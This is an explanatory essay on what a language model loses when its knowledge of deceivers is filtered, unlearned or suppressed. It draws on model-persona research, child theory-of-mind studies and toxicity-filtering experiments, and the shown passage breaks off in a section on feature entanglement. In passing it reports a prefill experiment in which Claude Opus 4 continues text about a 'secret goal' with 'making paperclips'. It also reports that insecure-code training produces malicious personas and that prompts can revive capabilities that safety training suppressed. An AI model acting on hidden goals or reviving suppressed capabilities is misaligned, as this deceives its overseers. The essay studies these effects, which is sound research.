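# What a language model loses when its knowledge of villains and deceivers is removed

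## What would be removed, and how the cost is measured

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on an enormous collection of human writing, which includes fraudsters' emails, trial transcripts, crime novels, propaganda and many stories about murderous computers, so the model can write in the voice of a liar or a manipulator when a user prompts it to. Some people concerned with AI safety propose preventing this by removing villains from the training text or by removing the ability from the finished model. How much this would harm the model depends on what else it loses in the process.

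A model whose training text contained no examples of how con artists talk might fail at all of these tasks: writing a novelist's scene in which a caller talks a widow out of her savings, telling an office worker whether an email signed by the finance director is genuine, explaining to a psychology student why intelligent people believe such callers, and advising a worried son whose mother speaks to one every evening. Or it might write an unconvincing con artist for the novelist but still flag the email, because the sender's address is wrong and plenty of honest text explains what a wrong address means.

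### How one model learns to write as many people

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe how developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model spends weeks or months learning to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which will continue almost any text a user gives it. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, using example conversations and rewards for answers that people prefer. It also teaches the model to refuse some requests.

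People wrote most of the corpus, much of it about other people, so predicting the next sentence well often depends on knowing what somebody wants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from a base model built by the AI company Anthropic. In a story the model completed, Linda hopes that a former colleague, David, will recommend her for a senior post. She does not know that he has been after the same post for months, and he writes her a lukewarm reference. Continuing such a story takes character modelling, which is predicting what a person with given beliefs, aims and traits would say or do. It also takes theory of mind, the ability to track what others believe, want and intend, including their false beliefs. David is a petty deceiver, and a filter aimed at villains would probably miss him.

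Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, built a toy version of this situation using an encyclopedia with equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors a different set, and O-type authors everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and carries no label. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them. Although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, 31% of the articles the network produced fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and the remaining 36% only an O-type author. A simple classifier could identify the author type of an unseen article with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through it. When Andreas set the initial state to the average for A-type articles, the network produced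 A-type propositions 89% of the time, although nobody had trained it to write as a given author on command.

Andreas's general account works the same way as his toy model. A writer with beliefs B and desires D forms an intention I, which produces an utterance U. The training corpus contains only the utterances, but because these depend on B, D and I, a model that predicts them well will tend to represent something like all three. Andreas warns that real models do this far less cleanly than the toy model.

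In these terms, removing villains means deleting part of the population that the writers and characters come from. The toy example suggests why the result could be odd. If somebody deleted every B-type article (Andreas did not try this), the O-type articles would still contain every proposition that B-type authors believe. The network could still learn all those propositions, but it would see no articles by writers who believed only those. A corpus that kept detective novels and court reports but lost con men's scripts would have a similar gap.

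### Why some people want the villains gone

Pretraining gives a model the ability to play many characters, as *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes, and post-training makes one of them, the assistant, the default. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the concern that if post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, the assistant's values come from whatever those fragments contain.

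Marks and colleagues started the private reasoning of Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic assistant, with the words "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that turns the world into paperclips is a stock figure in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues think it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded any such goal, so the model probably got it from those stories. This is good evidence about where a model's villains come from. But the opening left room for little except a secret goal, so we can't infer much about how the assistant behaves without it.

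Other findings support the same conclusion. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower body of text) on stories about human characters can pass those characters' traits to the assistant, although many of the traits were arbitrary quirks, such as bringing up crows. A model trained to write insecure code may also begin to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this by noting that malicious characters are among the kinds that would write such code, so the training strengthens them. By this reasoning, if pretraining had supplied no malicious characters, there would be less to strengthen. But they recommend adding good examples of AI to the training data, which a developer could do without removing any villains.

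A model's knowledge is what it can state or work out, as distinct from its propensities, which are what it tends to do. The paperclip case is a worry about propensity, but deleting text also removes knowledge, which the novelist and the worried son were relying on.

### Playing, recognising, explaining, advising

"Modelling" a deceiver covers at least four abilities. Playing a deceiver means producing his speech at length and in character, with the motive hidden from the victim but visible to the reader. Recognising one means telling false emails from true ones, which an ordinary spam filter can do without being able to write any. Explaining one means giving the reasons his method works, such as urgency, flattery or borrowed authority, and a model might learn these from a textbook on persuasion that quotes no fraudsters. Advising someone who faces a deceiver is more demanding, because the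 adviser has to guess both the deceiver's next move and what the person currently believes, then find words that the person will not hear as an insult.

A removal could hurt one of these and spare another, and which one it hurts may have little to do with what the developer intended. For example, a crude filter that deletes any document containing "scam", "fraud" or "victim" would remove police warnings, consumer advice and most of the psychology. It would leave much of what con men say to their victims, since they have no reason to use those words while working. The resulting model might imitate a con man rather well but be poor at recognising one. A filter that removed the con men's patter and kept the warnings could have the opposite effect.

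### Filtering, unlearning and suppression

Data filtering removes chosen text before the model trains on it. The unit can be a whole document or a single token. A token filter could drop a swindler's speeches from a novel and keep the rest, whereas a document filter would discard the whole book. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medical knowledge as their test case and found that filtering tokens preserved more of the model's benign abilities than filtering documents. Bengio and colleagues judge filtering effective against some undesired capabilities, but they note that filtering a huge corpus is expensive, filters make mistakes, and the quality of the remaining data can drop. These problems are made worse by the internet's many languages, the cultural biases of content moderation, and the fact that harm depends on context. Context is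 especially important when filtering text about villains, because the same scam script can appear in a criminal's handbook or in a bank's leaflet warning pensioners about fraud.

Unlearning changes a finished model so that it no longer shows some knowledge or ability. The developer assembles a forget set of material the model is meant to lose and a retain set of material it is meant to keep, then typically adjusts the model so that its performance falls on the first and holds on the second. Bengio and colleagues say that such methods can make models substantially safer, but that they also prevent some good uses of the lost ability and sometimes have unintended effects on other abilities. The knowledge or ability may also remain in the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, describes unlearning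 as a way to "actively suppress" capabilities, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that determined users can bring them back.

From here on, "suppression" means training a model not to show an ability it still has. Refusal training is a familiar example. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports the argument that safety fine-tuning often acts as a "wrapper" around existing capabilities. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some evidence for this. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. In one open model, OLMo-3, these vectors formed within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and post-training changed how the model expressed the traits without erasing the vectors. The study covered only four traits, so it does not show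 that this holds for villainy in general.

Only filtering and unlearning aim at removal. Filtering is meant to keep the model from ever acquiring the ability, and unlearning is meant to erase it completely, however often it falls short. Suppression leaves the ability in place and changes only when it appears. This is why, as *Deep Ignorance* (2025) observes, prompts can reliably draw harmful capabilities out of models that developers had fine-tuned not to have them. The novelist who gets a refusal still doesn't get her scene, but a different prompt might produce it.

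### Matched models, forget sets and retain sets

A capability cost is the loss in abilities the developer wanted to keep, measured against an otherwise identical model without the removal. To measure the cost of data filtering, researchers train two models of the same size, with the same settings and number of tokens, so that only the filter differs. They must replace the filtered text with other text, or the filtered model will have had less training. For unlearning, they compare the same model before and after. Deployed assistants seldom have a matching model to compare against, so when a commercial assistant writes a weak villain, researchers cannot tell from its score alone whether the cause is suppression, filtering or an unhelpful prompt.

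An invented example shows how a loss of ability can go unnoticed. Two models differ only in that one was trained without con men's patter. The forget set has 200 requests for a fraudulent caller's speech. The retain set has 1,000 questions, 950 on general subjects and 50 about why a victim believed a caller.

| Test | Items | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set: write the caller's speech | 200 | 160 (80%) | 50 (25%) |
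| Retain set: general questions | 950 | 760 (80%) | 765 (80.5%) |
| Retain set: why the victim believed | 50 | 40 (80%) | 25 (50%) |
| Retain set, all questions | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 790 (79%) |

The ability to explain the fraud fell by 30 points, but a developer who looked only at the first and last rows would miss this and think the removal had worked. Those rows show that the unwanted ability fell by 55 points and the average score on the retain set fell by one. The one-point drop is within chance, because a score near 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Questions about explaining the fraud make up only 5% of the retain set, so a 30-point drop on them lowers the average by 1.5 points, and five extra correct answers elsewhere raise it by half a point.

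Reporting the narrow score separately helps only if the test is large enough. A test with 50 questions per model can reliably detect a 30-point fall but not a 10-point one, because the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 9 points. Around 400 questions would reduce the error to roughly 3 points. Someone also has to decide which set each question belongs to. If the developer counts explanations of fraud as dangerous knowledge and moves them to the forget set, the same 30-point fall would be counted as successful removal.

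An open-book test puts the passage that holds the answer in the prompt. For example, a tester could give the filtered model a page on how scam callers manufacture urgency, then ask why a widow paid one of them. A good answer suggests that the model lacked facts but can still reason with them, while a bad one suggests a deeper loss. The test also bears on safety, because a page that helps the model explain the scam may also help it write the caller's script. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model does not need to know harmful information to provide it, and many models can now search the web.

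### What researchers have and have not tested

No experiment appears to have removed villains in general from a training corpus and then tested how well the model could play, recognise and explain them, or advise people about them. The available evidence comes from related studies. Some filtered toxic text, hazardous science or stories of misaligned AI out of training data, and some tried to make models unlearn particular knowledge or traits. Others tested deployed assistants on playing villains, doing security work and judging deception.

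The general reviews offer limited help in extrapolating from those cases to this one. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* similarly distinguishes complex fields such as science from simpler tendencies such as toxicity. Villainy involves both, since a con man's speech can contain knowledge of how invoice fraud works as well as a tendency to lie. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, it is not understood which types of capabilities data curation works for, and Bengio and colleagues call the relationship between training data and the resulting abilities "not yet fully understood". This agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Stephen Casper helped to write the *Singapore Consensus*, the *International AI Safety Report* and the paper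 on open-weight models, and the reviews rely on many of the same experiments.

Casper and colleagues raise two open questions about filtering. The first is whether it can limit harmful abilities that are closely intertwined with beneficial ones, as offensive hacking is with defensive security. The second is whether filtering one domain can have substantial unintended effects on another. For example, removing con men's patter from the training data might weaken a model's understanding of bargaining or of a child's fib. Comparing a pair of matched models could test this.

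## Arguments that knowledge of deceivers cannot be removed cleanly

Removing deceivers from the training text could damage a model's other abilities. A speaker's next sentence depends on what is true, what he believes and what he wants others to believe, whether he is lying or honest. If a model learns one way of working these things out and uses it to predict what everybody says, a developer may be unable to remove the part that applies to liars without damaging the rest.

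### Predicting what a liar will say next

In the third act of Shakespeare's *Othello*, Desdemona drops a handkerchief that was her husband Othello's first gift to her. Her attendant Emilia picks it up and gives it to her own husband, Iago, who wants Othello to think Desdemona is having an affair with a man named Cassio. Iago then tells Othello that he saw Cassio wipe his beard with the handkerchief that day.

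Suppose a model that was never trained on the play must predict that line from what comes before it. Several facts would help narrow down the possible lines: where the handkerchief really is, that Iago knows this, that he wants Othello to believe Desdemona gave it to Cassio, and that Othello would recognise the handkerchief but has no idea that Iago has it. A model that lost track of any of these would assign too much probability to lines Iago would never speak, such as an offer to give the handkerchief back.

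Nothing in that list is unique to villains. *A Dynamic Epistemic Logic with Lying and Theory of Mind Limitations*, a paper in formal logic, defines lying as saying a sentence while believing its opposite and intending someone else to believe the sentence. Andreas's account of an honest writer also uses belief and intention, and the liar only combines them differently. A few remarks about the play's events show how small the differences can be.

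| Remark | Is it true? | Does the speaker believe it? | What the speaker wants the hearer to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iago tells Othello that he saw Cassio with the handkerchief | No | No | That it is true |
| Othello tells Emilia that Desdemona was unfaithful | No | Yes | That it is true |
| Desdemona tells Othello that the handkerchief is not lost | No | No | That it is true |
| A playgoer says in the interval, "What an honest fellow Iago is" | No | No | That it is false |

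Othello believes his false remark, and that belief is the only difference between it and Iago's lie. The playgoer's irony differs from a lie only in the last column. Desdemona's row is identical to Iago's, but she lies because her husband's anger frightens her, so a filter could distinguish her from Iago only by her motive.

The play's final surprise depends on the same tracking. When Emilia learns who accused Desdemona, she keeps repeating "My husband?" A reader who expects this has remembered that she gave Iago the handkerchief without knowing why he wanted it. Being tactful also requires this tracking, since a guest who praises a dull dinner has to guess what the cook hopes to hear.

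*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes a base model prompted to play a dishonest car dealer. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To play the part well, the model should mislead A about the age and B about the mileage. An honest dealer would need the same record of what each buyer knows, and would differ only in using it to tell A the age and B the mileage.

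In the same paper, Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways a base model can produce a falsehood. It can make something up, repeat an error while playing a truthful character, or play a character who deceives. Regenerating the answer several times helps to tell these apart. Invented answers vary widely, while sincere errors stay much the same. For example, a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup will keep naming France as champions. A deceptive character may also be consistent with one listener, but will change the story depending on what each listener knows. Shanahan and colleagues insist that only the character, not the model, has beliefs or intentions. The paper is conceptual and contains no measurements.

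Andreas surveys earlier measurements that give some evidence for each part of the tracking. Belinda Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of two language models as the models processed text adventures and laboratory protocols. The classifiers recovered facts about the objects in the text with up to 97% accuracy, including facts that the text only implied. When the researchers edited the model's internal representation of a full beaker to mark it as empty, the model never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

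Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches somebody drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. When the prompt made Pat a physicist, the model had him predict that they would fall at the same rate. When the prompt said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had him predict that the ball would land first, then added that he was wrong. It kept the truth separate from what the character believed. In another story the model completed, Syd eats a colleague's lunch and refills the lunchbox from a vending machine so that she won't notice, which is a small but sensibly planned deception.

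Andreas describes these results as narrow slices useful for particular tasks, and he reports that models of the time had trouble with negation. The results do not establish that a model has a single general mechanism for tracking minds, which leaves a gap in the prediction argument. A model could use the same basic tracking for all speakers and still store some knowledge that only deceivers use, such as which excuses make people hand over a password. A developer might be able to remove that knowledge without much harm to the shared tracking. How much the two overlap inside a network is an empirical question, which researchers have begun to study with toy models of entangled features.

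If the overlap is large, a light removal leaves the model's shared ability to track people's beliefs and aims intact, and a prompt that supplies Iago's may be enough to make the model portray him again. A removal heavy enough to prevent this would also damage the model's ability to represent Emilia, the playgoer and the tactful guest.

### Recognising an impostor

A model can start generating text without committing to one speaker. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with a guessing game in which a user asks a dialogue agent to think of an object, then asks yes-or-no questions about it. A person would pick an object and stick to it. The model only has to give consistent answers, and if the user regenerates the final reveal, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits those answers. They suggest that a model's character is likewise a range of possibilities that narrows as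 the conversation continues.

An email signed by the finance director therefore starts with at least two possible authors, the director and an impostor. Bayes' rule gives the ideal way to shift belief between them as evidence comes in. In symbols, with I for "an impostor wrote it" and F for the features of the message:

P(I given F) = P(F given I) × P(I) ÷ [P(F given I) × P(I) + P(F given not I) × P(not I)]

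In an invented example, impostors write 2% of the messages an office receives. The combination of urgency, secrecy and a new account number appears in 60% of impostors' messages and 0.5% of honest ones. Of 10,000 messages, 200 come from impostors, and 120 of those have the combination. Of the 9,800 honest messages, 49 have it. So 120 of the 169 messages with the combination, or 71%, come from impostors.

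Now suppose that a filter has removed impostors' messages from the training data, and the model estimates that only 5% of such messages have these features. That gives 10 messages with these features from impostors against 49 from honest people, so the estimated probability that an impostor sent the message falls to 17%. If the filter has somehow removed the idea that someone claiming to be the director might be an impostor, the prior is zero, and no evidence can raise it because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

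Suppose the message also comes from an address outside the company, which is true of 50% of impostors' messages and 1% of honest ones, and that this second clue is independent of the first.

| What the model has learned | Prior | After the features | After the address as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| How impostors write | 2% | 71% | 99% |
| That impostors exist, but not how they write | 2% | 17% | 91% |
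| Nothing about impostors | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The model in the middle row does fairly well because it has learned from honest messages that directors rarely write like this or from such an address. Even without the address, it estimates a 17% chance of fraud, which is more than enough reason to phone the director before paying.

Filtering is unlikely to produce the extreme case in the bottom row, because language models generally give unlikely continuations a tiny probability rather than none. A tiny prior can be nearly as bad, since both clues together raise a prior of one in a million only to about 0.6%. But a corpus that kept newspaper reports of fraud would teach a model that impostors are much more common than that. A user who asks whether an email is genuine also gives the model a reason to consider that it might not be. People also start with a low prior for deception. *A Dynamic Epistemic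 Logic* reports that humans are generally poor at detecting deception, and it cites a theory that they assume by default that others are telling the truth.

The ability to play the impostor is much harder to preserve in this way. The novelist needs the particular phrases and excuses behind the 60% figure, and the order in which impostors use them. Knowing what honest directors seldom write helps her little with this, and the address doesn't help at all. If the invented figures are anything like the real ones, removing impostors' messages would hurt the novelist much more than the office worker.

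### Rebuilding a villain from a hero

Another argument is that removal would fail because a model can construct a villain by inverting a hero. This idea comes from an online essay on the "Waluigi effect", named after the mischievous counterpart of Nintendo's hero Luigi. According to the essay, training a model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the opposite property out of it. A reply, *thoughts on the waluigi effect*, sets out the reasons offered for this. Stories with a protagonist often have an antagonist too. Rules tend to appear near violations of them, so if a forum bans a subject, people have probably discussed it there. And traits are complicated to specify, but reversing one takes very little extra information.

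The last of these can be stated mathematically. The complexity of a character X, for a given model, is S(X) = −log₂ P(X), where P(X) is the probability that the model gives to X. Less probable characters therefore take more bits to specify. The claim is that S(villain, given the hero) is much smaller than S(villain). To use invented numbers, a model might give one particular crooked banker a probability of one in a million, which is about 20 bits. After a prompt that describes an honest banker at length, the crooked version of the same man might have a probability of one in eight, which is 3 bits, so the description would have supplied about 17 of the 20 bits.

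The essay is about how developers train assistants, but its reasoning also applies to filtering training data. A corpus without villains would still contain heroes, and a user could ask the model for a hero with the opposite values.

One experiment that Andreas describes gives the argument some support. Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews without showing it the star ratings. A single unit came to track whether a review was favourable, and it predicted the direction of the ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at its highest or lowest value made the network write praise or complaints. So a network can learn something close to a single switch for reversing an attitude. But this network had learned what unhappy customers say from the many complaints in its training reviews. The experiment does not show what the switch would have produced if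 the researchers had deleted every bad review before training.

*thoughts on the waluigi effect* raises two problems for inversion. The first is that many characters have no single opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher might be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. The opposite of a therapist might be a client, or someone who covertly attacks a patient's mental health. The second is that how likely a villain is to appear is separate from how competent that villain is. Optimising a model for honesty might make liars more likely to appear without making them better at lying. To see whether villains grow more villainous as heroes grow more heroic, it also scores some well-known stories out of ten for good and evil, based on one reader's impressions. The pattern is uneven. *The Lord of the Rings* gets 10 for both, while *Game of Thrones* gets 2 for good and 8 for evil.

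The distinction between probability and competence is important for removal. If an honest bank clerk's values were reversed, he would want a widow's savings, but nothing in the original description of him explains how to get them. He might need to keep her on the phone so that she can't ring her daughter, or give her a story to tell the cashier when she withdraws the money. Reversing a character's values changes his propensities but does not supply technique, which is knowledge. Some researchers conjecture that filtering affects knowledge and propensities differently.

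A model can still learn techniques of deception from texts that warn against or forbid them. For example, a bank's leaflet may warn customers that the bank will never ask them to move money to a "safe account", and inverting that sentence produces an instruction for a fraudster. Warnings, rules and codes of conduct describe what they forbid, often in useful detail, so a model can get more technique from inverting a warning than from inverting a description of a hero. To prevent this, a developer would have to delete the warnings, which are among the texts the office worker most needs the model to have read.

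### Children who learn to lie

If understanding minds and deceiving them rely on the same ability, then teaching someone to understand minds should also teach them some deception. Xiao Pan Ding and colleagues tested this in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* (2015) with three-year-olds who had shown no ability to lie. According to the Association for Psychological Science's press release, *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*, none of the 42 children had lied in ten rounds of a game in which they could have won a candy by misleading an adult about which cup hid it.

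The researchers randomly assigned the children to lessons about either mental states or the properties of physical objects. The mental-state lessons included a task in which a child finds something unexpected in a familiar container and has to say what a person who hasn't looked inside will think it holds. Afterwards, the children with mental-state training lied in about six rounds out of ten, and the others in fewer than two, South Carolina Public Radio (2015) reported. The effect lasted for more than a month. Ding and colleagues took the results as evidence that the children had absorbed what they learned about mental states and were using it to solve a problem, since they had to apply it to a game that differed from the lessons.

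*Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a replication, but it studied older children and lies told to spare someone's feelings. Schoolchildren in Shaoxing, China, received a disappointing present, such as a garbage bag or a crumpled piece of paper, and the adult who had chosen it asked how they liked it. The study kept only children who told her the truth, and 66 of them, aged nine and ten, completed the training and the tests. Over four weekly sessions, 32 of these children read and discussed stories about what characters think and want. The other 34 read stories about physical events.

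Two weeks after the lessons, the researchers repeated the test with a different bad present. Each child got one point for claiming to like it and another for a plausible explanation. The trained children averaged 0.81 and the others 0.21. Six months later the difference had disappeared, with averages of 0.38 and 0.44, partly because the untrained children had begun to tell such lies too. Improvement on a test of understanding story characters explained only 6.4% of the variation in lying after the lessons. One student teacher taught all the trained children and another taught all the rest, so some of the difference at two weeks may have come from the teachers.

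Studies without training give less consistent results. Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses that found a small positive association between theory of mind and lying. One found it about equally strong for kind and selfish lies. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, tested 109 preschoolers and found that those who better understood false beliefs told more lies to help others. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors* describes the wider results as mixed, but reports research in which understanding false beliefs predicted telling a lie, and understanding beliefs about beliefs predicted keeping the lie consistent afterwards.

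In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Children who better understood that people have different desires, and that people know only what they have had a chance to learn, went on to lie more. Understanding of false beliefs did not predict later lying, which fits poorly with the simplest version of the theory. In the other direction, children who lied more went on to better understand how beliefs affect emotions.

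That last result comes closest to the question about models. The training studies increased children's understanding and then observed more lying. Removing villains would take away examples of lying, which might reduce understanding, but the training studies don't show this reverse effect even if they are all correct. Zhao and colleagues did examine whether lying affects understanding, but they only observed the children, so something else may have caused both changes.

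Children are weak evidence about models for other reasons too. A three-year-old wants the candy and plays against a real adult, while a model in pretraining only predicts text. A child has heard few descriptions of fraud, whereas a model may have been trained on millions. The lessons may have changed the children's willingness to lie as well as their ability. The studies support the modest conclusion that, in people at least, some kinds of lying follow from understanding other minds, and teaching that understanding can lead to the lying.

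### Whether descriptions of deceivers would be enough

A developer who wants to remove villains can reply that a model could learn about deception from histories, court reports and psychology textbooks, which describe deceivers from the outside. On this view, the model may not need the scripts, letters and monologues in which deceivers speak for themselves.

For some purposes, descriptions of deception are better training data than examples of it. A report of a fraud trial works rather like an annotated example of lying, because it may include what the defendant told his victim, what was actually true and what the jury decided he intended. A fraudulent email contains only the words. If nothing marks it as false, a model trained on it among honest emails may learn only that finance directors sometimes ask for urgent payments. Andreas, although he was not writing about fraud, argues that inferring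 authors' hidden states from bare text is hard, and suggests that even a small number of documents stating their authors' beliefs and goals might improve a language model. He points to research on learning grammar, where a few dozen annotated examples made a dramatic difference.

The stories that Gao and colleagues used are a small test of the same idea. The researchers left out a story about a white lie because it resembled the test with the gift too closely, but they kept stories about other kinds of deception. In one, Hong wants a turn on the swing, so she tells her friend Ming that Ming's mother needs her at home. In another, a rich beggar tells a businessman that he can't afford food. The children read about these characters, discussed what each one believed, and then told a kind of lie that the lessons had not included.

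Descriptions seem to have been enough to teach an understanding of deception, so a model trained without first-person villains might still be able to explain a fraud to a psychology student. But that understanding was also enough to produce new lies. A developer who deletes con men's speech and keeps the textbooks may therefore preserve the model's useful abilities without removing its ability to lie.

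Descriptions of deceivers can also omit what they said. A history might record that a swindler won a widow's confidence over several weeks but quote nothing he said to her. The novelist needs those words, and the worried son needs some of them to be ready for the caller's next move. The fullest descriptions quote the swindler at length, so a filter that keeps them also keeps his speech. A token filter that cuts out the quotations leaves a report about manipulation with no example of it.

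The effect of removing deceivers' speech therefore depends largely on how far a deceiver's technique follows from his aims. Given what the caller wants and what the widow fears, a capable model might infer most of his lines. Deleting the originals would then do little harm to the novelist's work and little to protect the widow. Simple lies can surely be inferred this way, and the three-year-olds with the candy managed them after a few lessons. A fraud that lasts for months is more likely to draw on tricks that swindlers discovered by trial and error, and a model without their speech would be most likely to lack those tricks.

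## Training without toxic and abusive text

Developers have long removed "toxic" text from training data, usually meaning profanity, insults, threats and attacks on people's identity. In 2019 Google trained its T5 model on web pages after dropping every page that contained a word on a published list of obscenities, and several later models used similarly filtered text. Such filters remove only the most openly abusive villains. But researchers have trained otherwise similar models with and without this filtering and measured how much each ability suffers.

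### Five cut-offs and two corpora

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models to test choices about training text, including toxicity filters. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers used two corpora: C4, a 2019 snapshot of web pages, and the Pile, which combines 22 sources, including books, court filings and computer code. They scored each document for toxicity from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, a classifier trained on forum comments that people had labelled. They then deleted every document that scored above a cut-off, which they lowered from 0.95 to as far as 0.3 in different runs. They also tried deleting the least toxic documents instead.

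To test recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of offensive text and measured how well it classified new examples. To test production, they had the models continue a set of prompts and counted how often Perspective API rated the result as toxic. They also gave the models a large collection of general question-answering tests. The table shows the C4 results as percentage changes from the model trained on the whole corpus.

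| Documents deleted from C4 | Text kept | Recognising toxic text | Producing toxic text | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic (below 0.06) | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
| Above 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |

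At the strictest cut-off, production of toxic text fell by about half and recognition by about 5%. The falls were smaller for the Pile, at 31.1% and 2.7%. In the invented figures for the finance director's email, losing examples of bad speech also harmed production more than recognition.

The average doesn't show where recognition got worse. Longpre and colleagues used a score that is 100 when a model ranks every offensive example above every harmless one, and 50 when it guesses. On Social Bias Frames, a collection of offensive and harmless posts, the strictest filter lowered the score only from 91.2 to 89.4. On the fourth round of DynaHate, whose examples are designed to fool classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. The filtered model could still spot open abuse but was noticeably worse at spotting abuse that relied on disguise, as deceivers do.

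The tests also favor filtering in two ways. Each model was trained on labelled examples of abuse before the recognition test, whereas people who ask an assistant about an email don't first train it to recognise fraud. Perspective API also both selected the documents for deletion and scored the models' output, so some of the fall in toxic text may be a fall only in what that classifier detects.

Longpre and colleagues caution that the filtered models may have answered questions worse because they had less text to learn from. Their other runs suggest that what a developer deletes also matters. Deleting the least toxic 8% of C4 raised the average score by 1.7%, while deleting the most toxic 5% lowered it by 0.7%. A filter for badly written text raised the average by 0.7% even though it discarded more than half the corpus. However, training 28 models was expensive and the researchers did not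 repeat their runs, so differences of a per cent or so could be noise.

Two groups of questions come closest to testing whether a model understands villains. One is NarrativeQA, which is about books. The other tests common sense and includes SocialIQA, which is about social situations. At the strictest cut-off, scores on these groups fell by 1.4% and 1.3%, less than scores on questions about Wikipedia text (3.8%) or other web text (4.4%). These results give no sign that removing toxic text especially harms a model's understanding of stories or people.

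Filtering out toxic text may remove a lot of fiction. Books were the most profane and sexually explicit part of the Pile, although they were also among the best written. When Longpre and colleagues removed the books, 7% of the corpus, scores on common-sense questions fell by 6.5%. Models may learn about people from novels, but these results are too erratic to be strong evidence for it. Removing code and mathematics lowered the same scores by 5.8%, and removing the books slightly raised the score on questions about books.

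Small drops in benchmark scores can also be misleading when the benchmarks contain the kind of text that was filtered out. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) wrote a set of trigger phrases and used a language model to calculate how probable each phrase was after a given web page. They treated pages that made the phrases likely as harmful and deleted them. Models trained on the remaining text produced less harmful text and did marginally worse on standard benchmarks, partly because the benchmarks contained hate speech, which a filtered model predicts less well. The retain set therefore included some of the forget set, and part of the drop in scores was an intended effect of the filtering.

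### Why Meta left the abuse in

Meta decided against this kind of filtering for its Llama 2 models. *Llama 2* (2023) says the company excluded some sites with a lot of personal information but did no other filtering. Meta wanted the models to be useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and wanted to avoid accidentally erasing some groups of people from the data. It also expected an unfiltered model to need fewer examples in later safety training. The report says developers should deploy the models only after significant safety tuning.

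The worry about erasing people has some support. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and tested the filtering methods they describe. The methods reduced harmful text but also left vulnerable groups less well represented. People who write about suffering abuse name the same groups that abusers do, so a filter can remove both kinds of text. A filter for con men's speech might similarly delete accounts in which pensioners repeat what a fraudulent caller told them.

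How much abuse Meta left in depends on how it is measured. The classifier Meta used gave about 0.2% of the English documents a score of 0.5 or higher, while Longpre and colleagues' filter, with a cut-off of 0.5, removed 24% of C4. The corpora and classifiers were different, and Meta averaged the scores of a document's lines, so one vile line would barely change the score of a long page. If two reasonable definitions of toxic text can give amounts that differ by a factor of a hundred, definitions of villainous text could easily differ by more.

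Meta cited earlier research for its claim that models trained on unfiltered text respond better to safety training. If the claim is right, removing toxic text makes a model harder to control later, which would be a serious objection to removing villains from the training data for the sake of safety.

### Features that share a direction

*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea directly. It proposed that a model trained on plenty of abusive text represents abuse more distinctly, so a developer can suppress it later without disturbing much else. This is similar to asking whether a model's knowledge of liars overlaps with its general ability to track what people think, but abuse is easier to measure.

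A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A feature, such as whether a text is abusive, often corresponds to a direction in that space. A model represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and a developer who changes one feature can affect others.

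Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other feature:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other feature j

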